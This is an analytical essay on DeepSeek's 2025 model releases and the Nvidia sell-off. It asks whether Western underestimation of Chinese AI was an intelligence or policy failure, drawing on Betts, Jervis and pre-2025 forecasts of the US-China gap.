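# DeepSeek's 2025 Releases and the Difficulty of Estimating Chinese AI Capabilities

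## What DeepSeek released and what counts as an assessment failure

DeepSeek is an artificial-intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that came close to the best publicly available American systems on mathematics, programming and science questions, at a small fraction of their price. A week later technology shares fell steeply, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, lost more market value in a day than any company on Wall Street ever had. Many investors and researchers had plainly not expected a Chinese company to get so far so cheaply. Whether they should have expected it is harder to judge. That depends on who had estimated what beforehand, how sure they said they were, and what evidence was available to them.

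Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project, according to *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* by the Stanford researcher Charles Mok. High-Flyer was already using AI to make trading decisions. The Reuters article *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) relied on records that name Liang himself as DeepSeek's controlling shareholder, although people often describe the company as the fund's property. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) called DeepSeek an outlier with no strong connection to the Chinese government. An analyst who tracked Chinese AI through five-year plans and state investment funds would therefore have had little reason to look at it.

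### The models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training on a large body of text. DeepSeek's V3, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 a score of 88.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It describes V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, but reports that V3 trailed both on factual questions in English.

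V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas a conventional model uses all of them. Nearly every layer of V3 contains 256 separate blocks, called experts, and a small trained component, called the router, selects eight of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), only 37 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, are therefore active for each token. The arithmetic needed per token depends mainly on the active parameters, so such a model can be very large and still fairly cheap to run.

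R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 in September 2024. The extra text takes computing time, but it lets the model break a problem into parts, try an approach, detect an error and start again.

DeepSeek produced this behaviour mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and its parameters are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took the base version of V3 and gave it questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or coding tasks with test cases. The model generated 16 answers to each question, and each answer earned a reward, chiefly for being correct. The training method then scored each answer relative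 to the group as A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Nobody supplied worked examples of good reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the answers grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its own steps. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the researchers returned to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers and ordinary writing tasks. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so the later stages improved readability and general usefulness far more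 than mathematical skill.

DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Its licence also lets people modify R1 and sell products built on it. Running the full model takes a server with a great deal of memory, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models for less powerful hardware. Outsiders could test R1's abilities themselves instead of trusting the company's benchmark scores, but they could not determine from the parameters what the training had cost, how many chips the company owned, or exactly what text the model was trained on.

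The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), except for the market fall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3, a general model without long reasoning |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, the reasoning model built on V3 |
| 27 January 2025 | Fall in technology shares |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324, an improved V3 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528, an improved R1 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1, one model that can answer with or without long reasoning |
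| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, an experimental version |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

V3 had been public for a month when the market fell. Carew and colleagues gave V3's launch date as 10 January, two weeks after the date in DeepSeek's log.

DeepSeek's later 2025 releases refined the same line of models, in some cases with large gains. R1-0528 raised the score on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 87.5%. When it launched V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance at the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of that August. By then, expectations of DeepSeek had fallen. Sebastian Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, recalled seeing people on social media call the team dead, a one-hit wonder, because it had released no major new model in the ten or eleven months after R1. DeepSeek released a new generation, V4, in April 2026.

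### The market fall of 27 January

Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to a week later, based on app-store rankings, share prices and press coverage. Goodrich similarly recalled that nearly a week passed before Western media coverage surged. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's American app store.

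Nvidia's shares fell just under 17% that day, erasing $593 billion of market value, more than double the previous one-day record. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 3.1%, and an index of semiconductor companies lost 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020. Losses outside AI-related stocks were slight, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7% (Lincoln Daily News, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025*, 2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. President Trump called it a wake-up call and possibly a good thing. At least one portfolio manager with a large holding of Nvidia shares thought the sell-off was an overreaction and a chance to buy.

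The $593 billion loss probably doesn't measure how badly people had misjudged Chinese AI. The heaviest losses fell on companies that supply AI developers with chips, equipment and electricity, which have the most to lose if good models need less computing than everyone had assumed. Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%, and the power company Vistra fell 28.3%. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell 2.1%, and Alphabet, which owns Google and its Gemini models, fell 4.2%. If investors had mainly concluded that American models had lost their edge, the companies that sell those models would probably have fallen most. The comparison is rough, since Microsoft and Alphabet have many other businesses, and nobody could trade shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

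*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) supports this reading, citing market commentary that attributes part of the fall to DeepSeek's claims of efficient training, as distinct from the model's abilities. It also warns that nobody can attribute the whole movement to DeepSeek, because other important news came out in the same days. AI shares had rallied sharply the Wednesday before, on the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure. Nvidia regained about 9% on the Tuesday, according to Mok, and a price that moves that much overnight is poor evidence of what anyone had carefully estimated.

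### Capability, price and country

People who said that DeepSeek had surprised them were often talking about different things.

In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 matched the capability of OpenAI's o1. Outside experts broadly agreed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called R1 roughly equal to the o1 of the previous September. He was struck by the speed. In Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, he said that DeepSeek had an initial version of R1 only a couple of months after OpenAI's release, whereas Chinese companies had earlier needed far longer to catch up. But Guo and colleagues conceded that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and improved little on V3 in software engineering. OpenAI also had a successor, o3, on the way, which early reports described as much stronger than o1. R1 had come close to the best model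 then on sale, but that did not mean DeepSeek had caught up with the best American laboratory.

The surprise about price mixed up two figures, what DeepSeek charged for using R1 and what it said it spent on training V3. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens sent to o1 and $60 per million tokens that o1 produced, while DeepSeek charged at most $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's prices were about 27 times as high, which anyone could verify from the two price lists. The training figure, less than $6 million, was DeepSeek's own estimate for V3's final training run. It did not cover R1 or earlier research. Neither figure gives the full cost of building R1, and companies can sell below cost.

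DeepSeek's success was also surprising because the company was Chinese. Many observers had assumed that the American lead was safe, because the first Chinese answer to ChatGPT, from the search company Baidu, had disappointed people even in China, and American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. Goodrich said that the Americans had thought they were two years ahead of their Chinese rivals, but that the lead now looked more like three to six months.

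Different people held these beliefs, and one belief could be wrong while another was right. The comments that Froman (2025) gathered in *DeepSeek* from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations show how perspectives differed. Sebastian Mallaby described a dinner on the evening of the crash with machine-learning scientists who were excited, largely because a cheaper method might let academics without large budgets back into the field. Adam Segal reported national pride in China, where newspapers treated the model as a historic moment. An investor in Nvidia could have known that Chinese laboratories were strong and still have been wrong about how many chips a strong model needs, while an official could have been right about the chip figures but wrong about the lead. The claim that "the experts" misjudged DeepSeek is therefore uninformative unless it specifies which experts and which of these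 points.

### Surprise and assessment failure

A surprise is an event that a given group did not expect. An assessment failure occurs when an estimate is wrong by more than its stated uncertainty, is never made, or never reaches the people who need it, even though the evidence available at the time allowed a better assessment.

Surprise and assessment failure can each occur without the other. Suppose an analyst had written in mid-2024 that the best Chinese reasoning model would appear 3 to 12 months after the best American one. R1 followed o1 by four months, so the estimate would have been sound, though readers who remembered only the middle of the range might well have been surprised. Suppose another analyst had credited an obscure laboratory with a model it did not have. That estimate would have been badly wrong, but nobody would have noticed because nothing happened.

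The words "stated uncertainty" are important to this definition. The two-year lead that Goodrich mentioned is good evidence that people were surprised, but weak evidence of a failed assessment. Goodrich attributed the belief to "the Americans" in general, with no date, named forecaster or range, so nobody can score it. A critic could perhaps fault officials or companies for relying on it, but the complaint would then be that a proper estimate was missing, and the critic would have to show that somebody had the job and the means to make one.

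The condition about available evidence guards against hindsight. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design back through Google's 2020 work and several 2024 papers, and concludes that V3's architecture was unsurprising. The paper acknowledges that it makes this judgment with 20/20 hindsight. Once an event has happened, it is always possible to find documents that foreshadowed it. The condition is met only if a competent person who did not yet know the outcome would have picked out those documents from all the others.

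In her 1962 study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory material around it. She argued that American analysts had plenty of signals before the attack but could tell them from the noise only afterwards. Intelligence agencies call notice of a developing threat "strategic warning" if it reaches decision-makers in time for them to change policy or prepare.

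An assessment that is meant to give such warning can break in four places:

- **Collecting evidence.** Nobody gathers the facts that matter. DeepSeek was a private company with no close ties to the state, and Reuters could still write on the day of the crash that little was known about it.
- **Analysing it.** The facts are in hand and the analyst misreads them or gives them too little weight. The V3 report of December 2024, for instance, mentioned that the company had already used a model from an "R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning. A reader could have seen that sentence and thought nothing of it.
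- **Delivering a warning.** Somebody reaches the right conclusion, but it stays in a specialist circle, or arrives too late, or comes wrapped in so many qualifications that the reader misses it.
- **Acting on it.** The recipient gets a clear warning in time and does nothing, because other business is more urgent or because the warning contradicts a policy already in place.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Hiring more people to read Chinese technical papers helps if the problem is collection, but not if an agency's analysts had already read the papers and judged them unimportant. Ignoring a sound and timely warning is a policy failure rather than an assessment failure as defined here. It still belongs on the list because officials who ignored a warning may react to the event in much the same way as those who never received one. Telling them apart requires records of what they had read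 beforehand, which governments often keep secret.

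## Four answers to whether it was a failure

People who looked back on January 2025 disagreed about which of these steps had failed, and some denied that any had. Amy Zegart and others held that the government missed a warning that anyone could have read. Other critics blamed the theory behind American policy, which counted on chips and money to keep China far behind. Dario Amodei and several people close to the industry thought that only the reaction had failed. Older writing on intelligence by Richard Betts and Robert Jervis suggests that some surprises will happen however well analysts work. These answers overlap more than their holders tend to admit. Zegart and Amodei, for instance, both start from the claim that specialists were already watching DeepSeek but draw opposite conclusions.

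### A failure of warning

A couple of weeks after the market fell, Zegart, who studies technology and national security at Stanford's Hoover Institution, met with the university's computer scientists. In a recorded conversation (Economy and Zegart, 2025), she recalled that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but none of the AI faculty, because they had been following the company for a couple of years. Her host, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, had likewise found at a meeting in California that the news startled her and some of the other China experts, but not the people from AI companies.

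This counts as a failure of warning only if public evidence was enough to show that DeepSeek was a serious laboratory, people outside government noticed, and the officials whose job it was to know missed it.

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, points to public information that could have alerted analysts to DeepSeek. Chinese media were publishing admiring profiles of the company as early as 2023, describing its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), its premises in a well-known technology district and its new 1,950-square-metre office. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had written about it several times. The essay also suggests that an analyst with no interest in DeepSeek could have found it by tracking Chinese AI policy. Hangzhou ran China's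 largest programme of "computing vouchers", which repaid AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for computing power, so analysts had a reason to watch companies there.

The essay cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024. Yet senior figures from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that the release surprised them, and the essay infers that the intelligence agencies never turned their early interest into a warning. Brian Chau (2025), who founded an AI startup, writes in *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* that he never heard DeepSeek mentioned in Washington during 2024, according to an extract in the newsletter From the New World. He attributes this to a lag of about two years before common knowledge in universities and industry reaches the capital, which is as long as the lead that Washington believed it had over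 China.

Zegart called the episode a near miss. R1 did the United States little direct harm, but she worries that the country could similarly miss an advance that it could not match in time. The Cipher Brief essay proposes a new intelligence centre for technology and economics, yearly public assessments of emerging technologies, and looser rules on talking to American companies. Analysts must currently clear bureaucratic hurdles before contacting companies, because the agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection.

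The best objection is that the critics rely on hindsight. The Cipher Brief essay partly concedes this, admitting that the signs were there "if one knew where to look" and that secrecy makes it hard to know what the agencies knew. The signs are also weaker than they first appear. An office of 1,950 square metres might hold a couple of hundred people, which would not be unusual for a Chinese technology company. The vouchers point to a city rather than a company, and DeepSeek had a hedge fund's money anyway. To show that these clues meant something, a critic would have to count the other Chinese startups that had flattering profiles and new offices in 2023 but achieved little, and none of these writers does so.

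The testimony about who was surprised also needs to be read with care. Zegart gave no source for her claim about the CIA, and her colleagues were speaking after the event, when few experts would volunteer that they had been surprised. Someone could also have followed DeepSeek without predicting what it would do. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that six months before March 2025, few people in the West beyond "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of the company.

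Still, the hindsight objection is much weaker for the last weeks of 2024. DeepSeek published results for a preview of R1 in November and the full V3 report in December, and those documents contained much more information than a profile and a floor plan. The claim that government missed a readable warning is fairly strong for those two months and weak for 2023, though two months is not much time to change a policy.

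### A failure of theory

An agency could have read every DeepSeek paper and still dismissed the company if its analysts believed that nobody could build a leading model without a vast number of advanced chips. On this account, the information was available, but people's assumptions led them to misinterpret it.

Jacob Davis (2025), in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, makes the sharpest case that it was a failure. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, had described AI as resting on a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used in training). Money and effort spent on one part are not available for the others, so a government has to choose. Davis argues that Buchanan and other people connected with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, chose compute. If compute decides who leads, the United States should make more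 chips at home and keep them from China. The export controls of October 2022 followed from that reasoning. Then R1 matched or beat American models on several benchmarks with, by Davis's account, a tenth of the compute and funding. The advisers had "bet on the wrong horse". Davis also complains that investors who had made the same bet lost money within days, whereas the advisers kept their posts.

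Davis had been criticising this network since 2023, and the essay covers its members' jobs more than their predictions. But the belief Davis attributes to them was widespread. Yasir Atalan wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that, according to conventional wisdom, American companies held a decisive advantage, partly because of their enormous computing budgets. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to preserve that advantage. Atalan wrote that R1 cast doubt on the conventional wisdom and showed that the gap was narrower than people had thought.

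A bolder claim is that the controls helped China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that a shortage of computing power forces engineers to find more efficient methods, which they have little reason to seek when it is plentiful. If DeepSeek's cost figures are accurate, the controls may have sped up the progress they were meant to slow. Two analysts at CSET itself, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, later accepted part of this. CSET's summary of their work says that limits on computing "likely catalysed" some of DeepSeek's innovations. In *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that containment had never been possible, because the core ideas are decades old, the experts are spread around the world, and some finished models fit on a USB stick.

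At least one analyst at CSET, the supposedly mistaken institution, had seen the danger. In December 2024 Jack Corrigan warned that federal support for a single kind of AI, which only the largest companies can build, might leave the country exposed to "technological surprise from competitors like China". Davis dismisses this as a late hedge. It seems worth more than that, because Corrigan wrote it before the event, unlike almost everything else in this debate. But he named no company and gave no date or probability, so an official could not have known from his warning to expect R1.

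The investor and policy analyst Charles Ferguson, in the Taipei Times (2025), also called R1 the predictable result of a policy failure, but he wanted sooner and stricter chip controls, whereas Davis considered the controls a blunder. Ferguson thought they had arrived late, had been easy to evade and had gone largely unenforced, partly because American and Dutch companies lobbied to weaken them. He did not think people had trusted the controls too much, nor that China's progress was a secret, since the New York Times had run a headline in July 2024 saying that China was closing the gap.

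His facts supply the best reply to Davis, because if the controls barely restricted DeepSeek, its success cannot show that restricting chips is useless. *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, by the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, dates the first real restrictions to October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that performs about as well for this purpose as the H100 sold in America. With faster and better rules, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. Heim and Huang also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. He estimated that less efficient training doubled the computing power needed for a given result and that less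 efficient use of data doubled it again, so it is hard to use DeepSeek, which by his account needs four times the computing power, as evidence that compute is unimportant.

This reply defends the theory, but perhaps not the people who relied on it. Anyone who estimates Chinese capabilities has to account for the controls as they work in practice, including the delays, loopholes and smuggling. If an adviser told a minister in 2023 that the new rules would keep China years behind, that estimate was wrong, even if better rules would have made it right. The delay before the controls take effect is a good defence only for people who mentioned it beforehand.

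### No failure except the reaction

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after the crash, made the fullest case that nothing very unexpected had happened. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for tighter chip controls a few weeks earlier. He therefore had reasons to find R1 ordinary, but his argument can be judged on its merits.

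Amodei's argument rests on three regularities in how AI develops. Models improve steadily as they are trained with more computing power. Better methods make a given level of ability cheaper over time. Occasionally, researchers find a new kind of training in which the early gains cost very little. Amodei treated V3 as a case of falling costs. It came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, for much less money, and he estimated that the saving was no larger than the usual yearly decline in costs. He credited DeepSeek with real engineering advances and said that people should have taken notice of V3 in December, as Anthropic had.

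Amodei attributed R1's success to cheap early gains. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and all of them were still spending little on it, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to bring huge improvement. For a while, any company with a strong base model could turn it into a good reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage. If he was right, R1 came close to o1 because DeepSeek had a strong model ready when catching up was unusually cheap, and R1 would be weak evidence of whether DeepSeek could keep pace later. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

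Heim and Huang agreed that efficiency gains were to be expected, and noted that the preview results had been public for two months. They added that efficiency also helps whoever owns the most chips, because the same methods can produce a stronger model on a larger cluster. They also argued that public comparisons make Chinese laboratories look more competitive than they are, because American companies keep their best systems private for a time. Huw Roberts, in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that Western companies already knew and had tried many of DeepSeek's techniques. He attributed the crash to investors lowering their estimates of how much computing power AI would need and raising their estimates of the Chinese competition American companies would face.

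Amodei also answered critics of the controls. He argued that the controls were meant to deny China the millions of chips he expected the most powerful systems to require in 2026 or 2027, not to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands. If so, R1 did not test whether the controls would achieve their purpose.

Amodei concedes a point that weakens this position. He wrote that the first company to demonstrate the expected fall in costs was Chinese, which had never happened before, and he called this "geopolitically significant". Officials needed to know that a Chinese company could get there first. A forecast that some company will soon train a good model more cheaply does little to help a minister judge how far behind China is.

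Amodei, Heim and Huang, and Roberts do not produce a dated forecast of their own either. An event is easy to place on a trend once it has happened, particularly when the trend is loosely defined. Amodei guessed that training becomes four times cheaper each year. His team's published estimate from 2020, which covered only improved algorithms, was 1.68-fold. His essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also does not mention R1-Zero. A reader of the LessWrong copy noted that the ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, considered R1-Zero far more important than R1. The reader asked whether the big laboratories had already known that reasoning could emerge without worked examples, or whether Amodei was playing it down.

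The claim that specialists expected all this is also too broad. The Cipher Brief essay says that R1 surprised many leading American AI developers. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* calls DeepSeek an "open secret" but says the release still caught the industry off guard, even though AI companies study their rivals' papers closely. Probably many specialists knew of the company, fewer understood what V3 implied, and fewer still expected a model nearly equal to o1 in January. If the specialists did know, that would clear only them of failure and would strengthen Zegart's complaint about the government.

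### The comparison with Sputnik

Marc Andreessen's phrase "Sputnik moment" spread quickly, and people rejected it for different reasons. Roberts took it to mean that a rival had overtaken the United States, which R1 had not done. He thought a true equivalent might come slowly, if Chinese companies were better at using cheap models across the economy. It might also come suddenly, if Chinese researchers succeeded with another approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies invested only in larger models. Atalan at CSIS objected that the Soviet Union had built its satellite largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek depended on American chips. Tufekci found the phrase too hopeful. The United States could regain its lead through effort after Sputnik, but she thought AI expertise was already too widely spread for any country to dominate.

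In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), Maria Langan Riekhof and Herb Lin keep the comparison with Sputnik, putting both events in a class of surprises in which a rival behaves out of character. Americans were shocked that a country they considered backward had launched the first satellite, not that a satellite was possible. DeepSeek similarly overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI. The parallel is imperfect, since the Soviet Union was first and DeepSeek was second, but it explains why a model four months behind o1 could cause such alarm.

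What the government knew in 1957 complicates the comparison with Sputnik. CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), which accompanied the release of secret documents, says the satellite stunned the American public and press but not officials or the intelligence agencies. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), published in the agency's journal, reports that President Eisenhower's administration knew of the Soviet plans and expected a satellite to reach orbit by the end of 1957; the launch came on 4 October. If that account is correct, Sputnik was not an assessment failure, even though it greatly surprised the public.

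The CIA is not a neutral judge of its own record. Vince Houghton, a historian of intelligence, said in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that agencies sometimes release documents of this kind to protect themselves. He accepted that Eisenhower was well informed and understood why the Soviets had reached orbit first, but doubted that the president had foreseen the effect on public opinion. Eisenhower's grasp of the larger picture may even have kept him from anticipating it.

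The same doubt applies to DeepSeek. Predicting a rival's technology is a different task from predicting how voters and investors will react to it. An analyst who had described V3 and R1 perfectly would still have needed a separate theory of the stock market to foresee the sell-off on 27 January.

### Why some surprises may be unavoidable

Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganising the intelligence agencies cannot prevent major failures. The evidence before an event is ambiguous, so honest analysts cannot be certain. Leaders are short of time and have their own beliefs, and they often dismiss correct estimates. Betts thought that most major failures happened this way, and seldom because analysts had overlooked the relevant facts. Intelligence failure therefore cannot be cleanly separated from policy failure. Reforms made after a failure tend to fade, or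 to cause new mistakes while fixing old ones.

Betts gives examples in his footnotes. Israel's military command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. That autumn, Israeli and American officials ignored warning signs because finished intelligence reports had played down the chance of war. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American leaders made the opposite mistake by focusing on the latest raw reports at the expense of careful analysis. A rule to give raw reports more weight would have helped in 1973 but done harm in 1974.

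The same thing could easily happen with AI. If an analyst had predicted in early 2023 that Baidu would match ChatGPT, few people would have listened to that analyst's warning about DeepSeek in 2024. Langan Riekhof and Lin list other reasons why leaders may be surprised despite a warning: it came too early, it seemed improbable, more urgent business crowded it out, or it did not suit their plans.

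James Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a significant one. If that is right, the profiles and office plans that The Cipher Brief essay lists do little to show whether this was a failure.

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis asked the narrower question of whether the reasoning behind a wrong estimate was bad. He distinguished two meanings of failure. An estimate can fail to match what happened, or it can fall short of what good analysts should have managed with the information they had. People tend to confuse the two and conclude from a wrong answer that the method must have been poor.

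Jervis studied two cases, the CIA's slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979 and its belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had active weapons programmes. He found errors in both, but the analysts' inferences were not unreasonable, and at several points they fitted the available information better than the conclusions that proved correct. Better work would have made the agency less certain but would not have led it to the opposite view.

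This may be the most useful idea in the DeepSeek debate, though Jervis wrote long before it. In mid-2024, Baidu's weak start and the chip rules both pointed to a comfortable American lead, and Liang himself said that the embargo was holding DeepSeek back. An analyst could reasonably have guessed that Chinese companies would take a year or more to match the next American advance, and would have been wrong. A better analyst would have given a wider range that included a gap of a few months.

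Such estimates are especially hard in AI because the field moves quickly and important inputs are secret. A yearly assessment written in the summer of 2024 could not have mentioned o1 or DeepSeek's answer to it. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculated that the company's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800 chips. It could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips, because it is still very difficult to work out from a finished model what hardware was used to make it. American laboratories also keep their unreleased models secret, so outsiders trying to measure the gap are unsure of both American and Chinese capabilities.

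Taken too far, though, the argument that some failures are inevitable would excuse any failure. This one may still have been avoidable, and Jervis himself says that improvement is possible. He complains that agencies and their critics rarely state hypotheses that evidence could disprove. The comparison with war also fits DeepSeek only in part. Jervis describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders, in which the hiders usually have the easier job. DeepSeek may have hidden its chips, but it published its methods and gave away its models.

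AI forecasters also have an advantage over people who study surprise attacks. Wars are rare, so an agency gets few chances to learn whether its methods work. New Chinese models appear every few months, and anyone can test the open ones, so a forecaster who publishes ranges will soon discover whether they are too narrow. Betts claims that failures of intelligence and policy are inseparable. *A New Typology for Evaluating Warning Success and Failure in Strategic Surprise* treats this as a practical problem and judges the accuracy and timeliness of an analysis separately from how the warning was passed on. Separating them is at least worth trying wherever records survive.

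### The facts on which the answers depend

No amount of argument about the word "failure" will settle these disputes. Most of them come down to seven questions of fact.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| What had people predicted before 2025? | Davis's charge needs written predictions that chips would keep China far behind. If the forecasts had wide ranges that included R1, the charge collapses. If nobody made any, the fault is their absence. |
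| How large was the gap between American and Chinese models? | A steady gap of seven to ten months would support Amodei. A gap that shrank abruptly in late 2024 would be harder for him to call ordinary. |
| What did V3 and R1 cost to train? | If the cost was on trend, investors overreacted. If it was far below trend, even the specialists had something to explain. |
| What chips did DeepSeek have, and when did it get them? | Chips bought legally before October 2023 would favour Heim and Huang's point about delay. Large-scale smuggling would favour Ferguson's point about enforcement. |
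| What could a reader have seen in advance? | The missed-warning argument requires signs that set DeepSeek apart from its many Chinese competitors at the time. |
| Who in government received a warning? | If nobody did, Zegart is right about where the fault lay. If officials heard one and ignored it, the case looks more like those Betts described. |
| Can estimates improve? | Forecasters had a second chance after R1. If they did no better, as the surprise over the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 might suggest, Betts's pessimism gains ground. |

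## What was estimated before 2025, and how it scored

People in Washington took a two-year lead in AI for granted, and in 2023 and 2024 several prominent people said publicly that China was two or three years behind. A few others put the gap at about a year, and one eventually said that China had moved ahead. Researchers have since measured the gap, so these statements can be checked.

The check is rough because nearly all the statements come from essays and interviews, and none gives a probability. "Two years behind" is also ambiguous. It can mean that China's released models match American models from two years ago, that China is two years behind in the chips, money and skilled people that will produce later models, or that China will need two years to catch up.

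### Estimates made in 2023

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They judged the best of them "not far behind" Western models, for two reasons. Within a year of OpenAI announcing GPT-3 in May 2020, Chinese laboratories had built models with more parameters, and some Chinese models had set records on English-language benchmarks. Ding and Xiao knew that parameter counts were weak evidence, because later research had shown that the amount of training data may matter as much as size. They also found signs of a shortage of computing power. Huawei stopped training its largest model after 40 billion tokens, and Alibaba cut a planned 120-day training run to 35 days.

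Two months later, the same two political scientists appeared to say the opposite in a Foreign Affairs essay written with Helen Toner of CSET. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese researchers they had spoken with thought their country's language models were "at least two or three years behind", and perhaps more. The essay concluded that China trailed by "years, not months".

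Much of the essay's evidence concerned disappointing products. Forbes had praised WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system from 2021, for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic arithmetic and translation. The essay also described obstacles that would persist. Seventeen of the Chinese models it examined used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones, so most laboratories depended on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Censorship also made chatbots risky to release. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

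The June essay contradicts the April paper less than it seems to. The April paper covered models up to the end of 2022 and compared many of them with GPT-3, which was almost three years old when the paper appeared. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese laboratories had nothing close to it. But Toner and her co-authors also wanted Congress to regulate AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned the Senate that regulation might slow American companies and let China move faster, and a large Chinese lag helped their argument against that warning.

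Ding gave a more precise figure that month in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. The interviewer had gathered from conversations that Chinese models were "maybe a year" behind, certainly closer to that than to five or ten. Ding agreed, then said that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3's performance. He got this figure by comparing release dates, which makes it better evidence than the other estimates from that year. He also gave two reasons Chinese laboratories might stay behind: none of the 26 models used anything like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving answers with human feedback, and China's best laboratories had to meet commercial targets that left less room for experiments.

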